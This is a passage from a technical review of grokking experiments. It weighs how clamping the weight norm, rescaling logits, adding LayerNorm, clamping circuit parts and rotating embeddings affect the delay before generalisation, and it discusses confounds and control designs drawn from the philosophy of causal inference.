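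Rounding errors may have produced some of these late successes. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the clamp study's lead researcher, repeated two of the settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At 1.15 times the usual norm, precision made little difference, with median grokking times of 12,160 steps in 64-bit and 12,750 in 32-bit. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, but softmax collapse affected 31% of their training examples. The 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000, although the exponential law predicts about 26,000. A norm up to 1.15 times the usual value therefore only delays grokking. Above that, the true delay may grow faster than exponentially, or grokking may never happen.

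### A single rescaling barely matters

The researchers also rescaled the weights once, after memorisation, then let training continue freely. For factors from 0.70 to 1.30, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of the control. Holding the norm fixed changed the time to grok 7.3-fold over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15. The norm drifts back after a single rescaling, so the time to grok depends on the norm during the rest of the plateau. Networks that started with unusually small weights also returned to the usual norm and grokked at about the usual time.

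The repeated rescaling could itself slow learning, whatever norm it maintains. Truong tested this by training networks to step 800, after they had memorised, and continuing from each saved state in four ways. With *p* = 59 and 12 seeds, the median numbers of further steps were:

- 1,525 with the norm held at its step-800 value divided by 1.15
- 4,225 with no clamp
- 7,200 with the norm held at its step-800 value
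- 24,162 with the norm held at 1.15 times its step-800 value

The last two arms rescale the same network in the same way and differ only in the norm they maintain, yet one took 3.4 times as long, so the rescaling itself cannot explain the difference.

### Separating the norm from weight decay

The clamp reverses the shrinkage from weight decay at every step, so λ has almost no effect of its own. This also explains why the learning rate matters less than in free training, where it helps set how fast the weights shrink. Raising the learning rate eightfold under the clamp shortened the wait before the phase change by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

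Holding the norm low might still just be strong regularisation. To check, the researchers trained unclamped networks with weight decay λ from 1 to 8 and plotted the time to grok against the norm at grokking. Networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve, so their speed-up cannot be distinguished from the effect of stronger weight decay. Networks clamped at high norms (63 to 71) lay off the curve, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* concludes that no weight-decay setting reaches these slow states.

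That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison left out weak decay. Elsewhere the same paper gives a norm at grokking of about 63 for λ = 0.3, which matches the clamp at 1.15. With the exponents from the weight-decay sweeps, −0.64 to −1.1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 should multiply the time to grokking by 2.2 to 3.8, and the clamp at 1.15 multiplied it by 3.3. Weak decay may therefore reproduce this part of the clamp's effect. On sparse parity, the same researchers found that weaker decay could reproduce the high-norm clamps. For modular addition, perhaps only norms well above 63 are out of reach of weight decay, and rounding errors make the timings at those norms unreliable.

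### Separating the norm from relative update size

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* attributes the transition to the size of the updates relative to the weights. An update of a given length turns a large weight vector less than a small one. Even at a fixed learning rate, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 makes every update about 35% smaller relative to the weights.

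The grid of learning rates allows a fairer comparison. A network at norm 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.002 takes relative steps about 1.3 times as large as one at norm 0.85 with a rate of 0.001. If relative step size set the timing, the network at norm 1.30 should have grokked sooner, but it took 23,168 steps, while the one at norm 0.85 took 1,492. Relative step size cannot explain most of the effect.

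This argument assumes that the length of an update is proportional to the learning rate. AdamW nearly ensures this, but it adds a tiny constant to the recent size of the gradients before dividing by it. If the gradients become as small as that constant, the updates shrink too. Gradients are likely to be smallest in high-norm networks that already fit their training data very confidently. Recording the length of the updates would show whether the assumption holds.

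### Separating the norm from the size of the logits

A more serious confound is that larger weights produce larger logits. In an MLP with three weight matrices in a row, making each of them 15% larger raises the logits by up to about 50%. Truong separated the two by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it can change the logits while the clamp holds the norm. For *p* = 59 the medians were:

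| Held norm | Temperature | Logit scale at grokking | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 23.9 | 3,500 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 34.3 | 12,425 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,650 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,525 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,250 |

Interpolating to the original logit scale of 23.9 gives a delay of about 5,000 steps. Restoring the logit scale thus removed 83% of the extra delay without changing the norm, and 89% for *p* = 97. Memorisation time changed little, from 175 to 200 steps, so the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

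The norm therefore matters mainly because it enlarges the logits, which saturates the softmax and leaves little gradient to learn from. This supports the view of Prieto and colleagues that growing logits prolong the plateau. This explanation applies only to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With a squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the logits, and the temperature can hardly change it. Raising the norm still lengthened the time to grok 1.7- to 1.9-fold with squared error, compared with 3.4-fold under cross-entropy, so the norm must also delay grokking in some other way.

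### With and without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm rescales a layer's input, enlarging the weights that produce that input hardly changes the network's output. The clamp should then lose most of its effect, and it did. In one-layer transformers with LayerNorm, holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Without LayerNorm, the effect returned and was steeper than in the MLPs:

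| Held norm (usual norm = 1) | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 99,920 |

For $\rho$ up to 1.15, the time grew in proportion to $e^{15.45\rho}$, so raising the norm by 10% of its usual value made it nearly five times as long.

The LayerNorm networks also provide evidence about the effect of relative update size. When the output of a set of weights goes directly into a normalisation, increasing the norm of those weights leaves the function almost unchanged, but each update changes their direction less. The twofold delay suggests that relative update size has a modest effect.

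The unembedding is the one matrix that comes after the last LayerNorm and affects the size of the logits. Clamping it had no greater effect than clamping the others, which is not very surprising, because enlarging one matrix by 15% raises the logits by only 15%.

### Grokking at norms that should prevent it

A different training signal can lead networks to generalise despite a high weight norm. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97. An extra loss term encouraged similar internal vectors for pairs of numbers with the same answer. This raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, but 22 of 30 networks still generalised within 50,000 epochs.

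Howe then recorded the norm at every epoch in 15 of these runs and imposed the same sequence on ordinary training, with the same starting weights and data split. None of these networks generalised. Their logits grew to around 10,000 and the softmax saturated, whereas in the original runs the extra loss had kept confidence at about 0.6 to 0.7.

Avoiding saturation was not enough for a network to generalise. When the extra loss grouped the pairs at random, confidence also stayed moderate, but none of 20 networks generalised. When it grouped them by *a* − *b*, which requires the same sines and cosines as addition, 14 of 15 generalised, though typically no sooner than ordinary networks. The exponential law therefore describes how the norm affects ordinary training, but does not determine at which norms a network can grok under any loss.

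Combining the extra loss with a clamp at norm 45 gave the fastest results. All ten networks grokked, typically 8.6 times sooner than with ordinary training. The clamp alone might have caused this speedup, since holding the norm at 0.85 in the other transformers without LayerNorm made them grok about nine times sooner. The comparison has no run with only the clamp, so how much the extra loss contributed is unclear.

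### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

An experimenter can also clamp activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this with two-layer attention-only transformers in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new query image that matched one of them. The network had to output the matching label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to use the context. At first the networks guessed between the two labels and stayed at 50% accuracy. Their accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

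The researchers supplied one part of the circuit in ideal form throughout training and let the network learn the rest:

| Part supplied | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Similar jump, with little change in timing |
| All of the first layer's contribution | Much sharper jump, lasting 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
| The second layer's attention to the correct label | Smooth fall |
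| Copying of the attended label to the output | Short plateau, then a quick jump |
| The first layer's contribution and the copying | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the jump: the first layer passes each token's identity forward, the second layer matches the query to the right key, and the attended label gets copied to the output. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this creates a plateau. Let *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well the network performs each part, with a target of 1 for their product. Gradient descent gives

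$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and similar equations for *b* and *c*. As with separate key and query weights, each grows slowly while the others are small. If a clamp sets *b* and *c* to 1, the equation becomes *da*/*dt* = 1 − *a*, and *a* rises smoothly from the first step.

The timing of the jump therefore need not depend on a single bottleneck, and it also depends on the data. More image classes made matching take longer to learn without slowing copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump, and only the clamping experiments showed that the reasons were different.

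The results are also relevant to smeared keys, which provide the previous token's identity without a first-layer head. Supplying only the head's attention to the previous token had little effect, because the network still had to learn to pass the information on and use it, but supplying the head's whole contribution had a large effect. Part of that effect may have come from the clamp giving the second layer the previous and current tokens separately, whereas an ordinary network has to disentangle them. Like the experiments that bias attention towards the correct positions, these clamps give the network part of the solution.

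Copying the first layer's weights from a finished network would have been less reliable. When Singh and colleagues tried it, the second layer learned much faster if the copied weights came from a run with the same random initialization as its own. Different networks store the same information along different directions, so a second layer with a different initialization has to learn which directions the copied layer uses.

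Progress measures would not have revealed the contrast between matching and copying. The researchers took snapshots of an ordinary run, repaired the matching in each one and measured the remaining loss. The loss still dropped abruptly across the snapshots, even though copying develops smoothly when the matching is in place from the start. In an ordinary run, copying can't develop until the other parts do, so tracking it there does not show how it would develop by itself.

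### Turning the embeddings towards the solution

A single change in the right direction can have a lasting effect, unlike a single change to the norm, whose effect fades. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to compose permutations in S5. Before training, they used the multiplication table to calculate a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional embedding space in which the embeddings should end up. They measured alignment as the share of the embeddings' squared norm inside that subspace. Alignment started at about 16/120, or 0.13, and reached a median of 0.91 by the end of ordinary training. The networks memorised the training pairs by step 390 but did not grok until a median of step 64,050.

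At step 5,000, the researchers rotated the embeddings towards the subspace and changed nothing else. This shortened the delay for all five seeds, by a median factor of 2.2. Restarting without the rotation reproduced the original run step for step, so the restart did not cause the change. At step 30,000, the same rotation shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4.

The experiment is good evidence that alignment affects the delay, but weak evidence that it matters more early in training. Jeong and colleagues argue that an earlier rotation helps more because the network is searching for the subspace and has further to go. However, most of the difference arises because less of the delay remained by step 30,000. For a typical network that would grok at step 64,000, the two figures imply that the rotation cut the remaining wait by a factor of about 2.4 at step 5,000 and 2.1 at step 30,000.

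A rotation could also help just by concentrating the embeddings in fewer dimensions. The researchers ruled this out for rotations at the start of training by showing that rotating the embeddings towards a random 16-dimensional subspace gave no speed-up. They do not report the same control at step 5,000. Rotating the embeddings away from the predicted subspace did no lasting harm, because training reversed the change within 1,400 steps.

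They also tested whether networks leave the plateau when random noise in the gradients pushes them over a barrier. If so, more noise should make grokking happen much earlier. But when the researchers made the noise a hundred times as powerful, the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10, and networks still grokked when the gradients were exact. Weight decay affected the delay much more.

The same theory allowed an unusually firm test of prevention. Throughout training, the researchers confined the embeddings to subspaces in which some permutations look identical. No later layer can tell these permutations apart, so the researchers could calculate the maximum accuracy in advance. Across 163 setups, the networks levelled off within 3% of that maximum on average. Unlike the apparent prevention in the norm clamp, this result does not depend on when the experimenter stops training. It shows that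 the network needs the missing information, but not that it spends the delay searching for the subspace.

### When suppression works and boosting does not

In the rotation experiment, pushing towards the solution helped, while pushing away from it did little. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found the opposite pattern on one of three tasks. Xu measured how much the result of two successive updates depends on their order. This order-dependence, which indicates how curved the loss is around the current weights, rose well before grokking.

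Xu suppressed it by removing or penalising the part of each gradient that pointed outside the few directions in which the weights had mostly moved during an ordinary run. Xu boosted it by giving the weights one large push or repeatedly adding noise. The tasks were modular arithmetic, SCAN (translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions) and counting how many brackets are open at each point in a string.

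| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Bracket counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push | No effect | No grokking | About 50% sooner |
| Repeated noise | No effect | Somewhat sooner | About 40% sooner |
| Gradient part removed | No grokking | Much later | About 50% later |
| Gradient part penalised | No grokking | No grokking | Later |

Suppressing a quantity tests whether the network needs it, and boosting it tests whether having too little slows learning. On modular arithmetic, the network seems to need movement in the extra directions, but more of it does not help, so something else must limit the speed of learning. An experimenter who tried only suppression could easily assume that a quantity the network needs also limits how fast it learns.

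Even the claim that grokking requires movement in the extra directions is uncertain, because suppressing it leaves the weights only a few directions in which to move freely, which might slow almost any learning. On SCAN, the penalty prevented grokking within the time allowed, while removing the movement completely only delayed it. If the extra directions were all that mattered, the penalty should have done less damage, since it is the milder treatment. Removing a random part of each gradient, equal in size to the part suppressed, would be a useful control.

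The speed-up on SCAN is also doubtful. The network with added noise grokked at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for three ordinary runs. But in the paper's main experiments, ordinary networks with the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200. The bracket-counting result is more convincing because both kinds of boosting helped and the effect grew with their strength.

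### From "causal" to "interventional"

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, changed how they describe their evidence because of side effects like these. They track how evenly a network's internal vectors vary across their *d* dimensions:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the variation along the *k*-th principal direction. This entropy is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along only one. In one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell to about 0.61 shortly before each of ten networks grokked.

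To keep it from falling, they replaced each vector during training with a mix of 90% itself and 10% another example's vector. The mean time to grok rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps (p = 0.044). In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the same path as in ordinary training. Of these runs, 28 grokked, taking 22,664 steps on average, so a change in the norm cannot explain the delay.

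Earlier versions of the paper called this evidence "causal". Truong and colleagues now call it "interventional", including in the title, because they controlled only the norm, and mixing the vectors might also alter the gradients, AdamW's running averages or the behaviour of attention. However, one proposition still describes the fall in entropy as the "primary causal driver" of generalisation.

The more cautious word is justified, because the mixing does not act on the entropy directly. If the two examples are unrelated, as they should be in a randomly ordered batch, and Σ is the covariance of the original vectors, then the covariance of the mixed vectors is

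$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,\Sigma = 0.82\,\Sigma.$$

The mixing shrinks all the variation by the same factor, so it does not directly change the shares $p_k$ or the entropy. If entropy stayed high during training, that was because the mixing changed what the network learned, which could also have delayed grokking in other ways. The paper reports that the mixing kept entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks eventually grokked, so crossing the threshold cannot be necessary. Crossing it is not sufficient either, because the entropy in an MLP fell to 0.15 and the network did not grok within 80,000 steps. A real clamp would adjust the vectors at every step to keep the shares $p_k$ fixed, and would need a control that disturbs the vectors equally without changing those shares.

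## When one change alters many things at once

Almost every change described so far affects more than the proposed mechanism. Weight decay shrinks the weights and affects the logits, and smeared keys also help heads unrelated to induction. Philosophers of causation have worked out which kinds of side effects ruin an experiment and which an experimenter can deal with.

### The condition that a fat-handed change breaks

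Let *I* be the experimenter's change, *X* the time at which the mechanism forms and *Y* the time at which the ability appears. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote four conditions that the philosopher James Woodward set for *I* to test whether *X* affects *Y*:

1. *I* causes *X*.
2. *I* overrides all other causes of *X*.
3. Every causal path from *I* to *Y* goes through *X*.
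4. *I* is statistically independent of other causes of *Y* that bypass *X*.

A fat-handed intervention breaks the third condition. The fourth fails if, for example, the altered networks also happen to get a better learning rate.

Timing tests rarely meet the second condition. Smeared keys make induction easier but do not dictate when an induction head forms. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call such interventions "soft", as opposed to "hard" ones that set the cause outright. A soft intervention can still be informative. Suppose that it brings the mechanism forward by α steps, that each of those steps brings the ability forward by β steps, and that side routes bring the ability forward by a further δ steps. If these effects simply add up, the shift in the ability divided by the shift in the mechanism is

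$$\frac{\alpha\beta + \delta}{\alpha} = \beta + \frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

Without side routes, this ratio equals β, even if some hidden factor also influences both times. With side routes, it can be far from β. For example, if the mechanism and the ability both arrive 500 steps early, the ratio is 1 whether the mechanism accounts for the whole shift (β = 1, δ = 0) or none of it (β = 0, δ = 500).

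Scheines (2005), in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, distinguishes two kinds of fat-handed intervention. If *I* affects *Y* directly, the inference fails. If *I* affects *Y* through some other variable *Z*, the experimenter can measure *Z* and compare cases with the same *Z*. Truong and colleagues did something similar in their vector-mixing experiment when they made the weight norm follow its ordinary path. But such controls account only for the variables that someone has thought of.

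Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that some fat-handedness cannot be removed. Their example is a mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of changes in the plant's cells, so nobody can make the leaves fold without changing the cells. Similarly, nobody can change the weight norm without changing individual weights. Rescaling all the weights and shrinking a single matrix may affect grokking differently, even if both produce the same norm. A claim about the norm is therefore safer if several ways of changing it give the same result.

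### A study of depth, architecture and activation

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) tried to separate the effects of several design choices. They trained networks on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs, and measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy. They report enough settings for a reader to check one comparison against another.

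Their comparison of a one-layer transformer with an MLP changed twice as they adjusted the settings:

| Settings | Mean MLP delay | Mean transformer delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | – | – | 2.18 |
| Corrected settings | 45,600 | 50,800 | 1.11 |
| λ tuned for each | 26,800 | 50,800 | 1.90 |

The gap between the transformer and the MLP widened because doubling the MLP's weight decay, λ, made the MLP faster. Raising the transformer's λ from 1 to 5 left its mean delay unchanged. Manir and Rupa say that the middle ratio was so small because the transformer's λ was badly chosen, but bad tuning slows a network down, so fixing it should have narrowed the gap further.

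For the transformer, λ = 5 looked best in a first round with three seeds, where the mean delay was 24,000 steps, but the mean rose to 50,800 with five seeds. Picking the best of six settings from three seeds each favours settings whose seeds happened to give short delays. The final ratio of 1.90 is also uncertain, because the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps. A rough 95% interval for the difference in mean delay runs from 24,000 steps shorter for the transformer than for the MLP to 72,000 steps longer.

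The optimisers also differed throughout, with AdamW for the transformers and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for the MLPs, so any gap between them could come from either the architecture or the optimiser. Even the values of λ are hard to compare. Manir and Rupa note that the transformer's best λ is 5,000 times the MLP's, but if the MLPs used coupled decay, as is usual with their optimiser, then by Kim's formulas the weights shrink by 0.03% per step in the MLP and 0.5% in the transformer, only about a 17-fold difference.

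Another difference is the mirror-image symmetry that also complicates Yildirim's uniform-attention experiment. The MLP first adds the embeddings of *a* and *b*, so its output is the same for either order. The effect is clear in the example run, where held-out accuracy during the plateau was 19.9%. The paper describes this as near chance, but chance is about 1%. The accuracy instead matches the share of held-out pairs whose mirror image is in the training set, which is roughly 20%.

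The transformer adds position vectors and does not get these extra pairs automatically. The same rough calculation as for uniform attention gives the MLP an effective training share of 36%. The extra data alone would then speed it up 3.3-fold, which is more than the whole gap. The architectures could therefore differ in speed for a reason unrelated to attention.

### When the ranking of activations reverses

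An activation function is the non-linear step inside an MLP layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smoother version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. Manir and Rupa compared them in four-layer MLPs under two settings:

| Activation | Learning rate 0.01, λ = 0.002, width 256 | Learning rate 0.03, λ = 0.0005, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 grokked | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
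| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

GELU is the worst choice in one setting and 4.3 times faster than ReLU in the other. The learning rate, weight decay and width all differ between the settings, so the table doesn't show what caused the reversal. In a separate sweep at the second setting's learning rate and width, raising the weight decay λ to 0.002 was enough to stop all three GELU networks from fitting even the training data. Manir and Rupa did not run ReLU or tanh in that configuration, so it remains unclear whether those functions tolerate stronger decay or benefited from the lower learning rate or smaller width.

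GELU's advantage over ReLU also appeared on multiplication, where it was 3.8-fold. But Manir and Rupa tuned λ only for GELU, so the advantage over a well-tuned ReLU network could be smaller.

### What the depth comparison compared

In the depth experiment, four of five two-layer networks grokked, none of the four-layer networks did, and three of five eight-layer networks did. The two- and four-layer networks were plain MLPs of width 256. The eight-layer network had several other features:

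- twice the width
- residual connections, which add each block's input to its output
- LayerNorm
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient

Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilisation to grok. But in their activation experiment, plain four-layer GELU networks grokked on all five seeds at width 512, with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay.

The failed four-layer networks also provide little evidence about grokking, because a network that never fits its training data has no grokking delay to measure. They used the same settings as the GELU networks that failed in the activation experiment. The paper suggests in its discussion of depth that these networks were stuck in a memorised solution, but says in its discussion of activations that weight decay prevented them from memorising at all. The second explanation fits the data, since the paper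 lists no step at which any of the five reached 99% training accuracy.

Whether onset comes earlier with two layers or with eight depends on how one treats failed runs. Among successful runs, the mean onset was 74,000 steps with two layers and 35,333 with eight. The restricted means, which count each failed run as 400,000 steps, are 139,200 and 181,200, so the order reverses. The experiment therefore does not establish any effect of depth.

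### Similar norms and different delays

Manir and Rupa also propose that networks of a given width grok at a characteristic weight norm. In five networks of width 512, with one seed each, the root-mean-square weight at grokking ranged from 0.016 to 0.025. The ReLU and GELU networks grokked at almost the same value, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. They conclude that the activation function sets how fast the norm falls to a fixed threshold.

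The GELU network also had twice the weight decay, which accounts for part of that 6.9-fold difference. At equal weight decay, the difference was 3.3-fold. A shared norm at grokking also does not imply a threshold. The two transformers grokked at norms of 0.025 with λ = 1 and 0.016 with λ = 5. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports the same pattern in MLPs, where the norm at grokking fell from 63 to 49 as λ rose from 0.3 to 3. At λ = 3, changing the learning rate altered the grokking time sevenfold but changed the norm at grokking by no more than 1%.

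Weight decay and the gradients may balance at a certain norm, where the network stays until it groks for another reason. Clamping the norm showed more directly that networks can grok above their usual norm.

Manir and Rupa's conclusion about weight decay holds up better. In the MLP, raising λ tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, shortened the delay by a factor of 8.7, and doubling it from there prevented memorisation. But the narrow range they describe applies only to the MLP. The transformer grokked on every seed at every λ tested from 0.1 to 5. Their general warning that tuning can produce apparent differences between architectures also holds, and their own changing ratio is a good example.

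### Weight decay changes how far each update turns the weights

Weight decay can speed up grokking even if small weights have no advantage in themselves. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves a network's function unchanged, as LayerNorm can roughly ensure. Only the direction of the weights then matters, so what counts is the size of each update relative to the weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues define the effective learning rate as

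$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2} \ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert} \ \text{ for Adam and similar optimisers},$$

where *w* is the vector of weights. Gradient descent has the square because longer weights also produce smaller gradients. Adam largely cancels that effect by rescaling the gradients. With Adam, halving the norm has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

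Lyle and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay together in one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, learning addition modulo 117. In half of the experiment they let the weight norm change freely, and in the other half they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm. With rescaling, the networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds. Without it, they needed strong weight decay to do so. A falling norm was therefore unnecessary as long as the updates stayed large enough relative to the weights.

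When the researchers added LayerNorm and changed nothing else, the rescaled networks no longer generalised. Their explanation is that LayerNorm enlarged the inputs to attention, which made attention too concentrated, and rescaling stopped the network from shrinking its key and query weights to compensate. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's own scale parameters restored generalisation. The effect of holding the norm fixed therefore depended on the architecture, and testing only one of the two would have been misleading.

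The team then trained networks with LayerNorm, rescaling and this extra decay at a learning rate too low for grokking, and raised it after different lengths of time. The networks grokked soon after the rate was raised to 0.01, even when that happened after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not make them grok. Because the onset of grokking moved with the switch to 0.01, this is very convincing evidence that the learning rate was the cause.

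In the norm-clamp experiments, by contrast, relative update size explained little of the timing. The two results are compatible if updates must be large enough to change the network's features, while other factors, such as the size of the logits, determine the timing above that level. In a network without LayerNorm, holding the norm fixed also limits the size of the logits, so the first experiment does not isolate the effective learning rate. Weight decay also counteracts the naïve loss minimisation and the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues studied.

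An experimenter could isolate the effective learning rate by recording the weight norm throughout a run with weight decay, then training a second network without decay at a fixed norm. At each step, the experimenter would set the second network's learning rate so that its ratio to the norm matched the first run's. In a network with LayerNorm, similar delays in the two runs would mean that the larger relative updates were enough to cause the delay.

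### Did the network learn the same algorithm?

A change in architecture can also switch a network between the clock and pizza algorithms. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found the clock in transformers with ordinary attention and the pizza in transformers whose attention could not adapt. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the two numbers' vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

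The right-hand vector encodes half the sum of the angles, which is enough to identify the answer. The factor in front can be negative, so the network also needs something like an absolute value. If *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is close to zero and that frequency carries little information, but other frequencies can make up for it.

Gradient symmetry distinguishes the two algorithms. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the two vectors matters, so nudging *a*'s vector changes the output exactly as much as the same nudge to *b*'s vector. In the clock algorithm the network multiplies the two vectors' entries, so the effect of nudging one vector depends on the other. The test can't identify the algorithm in Manir and Rupa's MLP, because that network adds the embeddings at the start and would show perfect symmetry whatever algorithm its later layers used.

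Later work disputes how different the two solutions are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. With *p* = 59, for example, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to *a* also responds to *a* ± 4, because 59/15 is close to 4. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and together the groups single out one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits, finds equivalent representations in networks with uniform attention and networks with trainable attention, and concludes that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

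Both descriptions can be right, because networks can share an overall strategy while their components carry it out differently. For a timing test, the relevant level is the one where the proposed bottleneck lies. If the hypothesis is that attention must learn to multiply, a network that never multiplies has avoided the bottleneck, even if its representations look the same. If the hypothesis is that the network must find useful frequencies, the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms may not matter.

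### When the marker moves instead

Timing tests also rely on a marker to show when the mechanism formed, and the same change can alter how that marker relates to the ability. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions that they use. It falls as training goes on. Truong measured how much of the total fall had happened by the time of grokking:

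$$\text{share complete} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}}$$

On addition modulo 59, the share of the rank's total fall completed by grokking was 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, 0.25 in the same transformer with LayerNorm, and 0.66 in an MLP. If the rank fell from 100 to 10 in both transformers, it would be about 22 at grokking without LayerNorm and 78 with it. A researcher who dated the mechanism by when the rank passed 50 would place it before grokking in the first transformer and after grokking in the second, even if the Fourier solution formed at the same time in both.

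The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the comparison used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps. The final rank can also be misleading. Some MLPs with weak weight decay levelled off at a rank of about 22 after grokking and dropped to about 4 much later, so stopping one of these runs at rank 22 would have given a different share.

Truong added only LayerNorm, but LayerNorm combines several operations and acts at several points in the network. Truong suspected the rescaling and wrote down two predictions before the next test. A transformer that only rescaled its embeddings would have a share below 0.40, and its rank would fall as its weight norm rose after grokking. The second prediction came true, but the share was 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation. Rescaling deeper in the network, where LayerNorm also acts, could still have an effect.

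Truong cites Manir and Rupa's ratio of 1.11 as evidence that differences between architectures come mostly from tuning. Manir and Rupa replace that figure with 1.90 in their paper, though the abstract still features 1.11. The LayerNorm result does not depend on either figure because it comes from comparing two otherwise identical transformers.

### Matching controls to confounds

No single control deals with all these problems. Each of the following addresses a particular alternative explanation:

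| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would support the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect | Sham change of equal size | The sham moves the onset just as much |
| Another feature changed at the same time | Factorial design | The shift follows the other feature |
| The settings happened to suit one network | Tune each network | The difference disappears after tuning |
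| The change helps on every task | Negative control task | The onset moves where the mechanism has no role |
| All of training speeds up | Dates of unrelated training events | They move by a similar factor |
| The altered network uses another solution | Comparison of the finished algorithms | The proposed mechanism is missing or different |
| The groups of runs differed in some other way | Reversing or delaying the change | The onset does not follow the switch |

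A sham change should keep everything about the real change except the ingredient under test. In one-layer models, for example, a sham could smear values instead of keys. If the sham and the real change are meant to be equal in size, "size" needs a definition, because two changes can move the weights equally far but alter the network's outputs by very different amounts. The best quantity to match is the one that would be responsible if the alternative explanation were true.

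A factorial design tests every combination of the features. With residual connections and LayerNorm, there are four kinds of network. Let $T_{RN}$ be the typical onset time with both, $T_R$ and $T_N$ the times with only one, and $T_0$ the time with neither. The quantity

$$\frac{T_{RN}/T_N}{T_R/T_0}$$

is 1 if residual connections change the onset by the same factor with and without LayerNorm. If it is far from 1, asking for "the effect" of residual connections has no single answer. Lyle and colleagues' reversal is an extreme case, in which holding the norm fixed helped without LayerNorm and prevented generalisation with it.

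If every network uses the same training settings, the change may look helpful only because those settings suit it. Tuning each network separately reduces that risk, but the learning rate and weight decay then differ too, and could account for the shift in timing. Both comparisons are therefore worth reporting. Each network should get the same number of tuning runs, and the final comparison should use new seeds.

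A negative control task is most informative when the change has no effect on it, which was not the case for the sphere on permutations. Events within the same run can also serve as controls. For example, one could check when a language model learns common word pairs, which does not require induction. If the model both learns these pairs and forms induction heads 30% earlier, the change has probably sped up training in general.

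Reversing a change works best as a test before the mechanism has formed. If smeared keys are still needed halfway through the plateau, removing them then should eliminate most of their advantage. Removing them after the transition instead tests whether the finished mechanism depends on them.

### Redesigning the depth comparison

Manir and Rupa's depth experiment is a good candidate for these controls. One could hypothesize that extra layers prolong grokking by slowing the formation of the Fourier solution.

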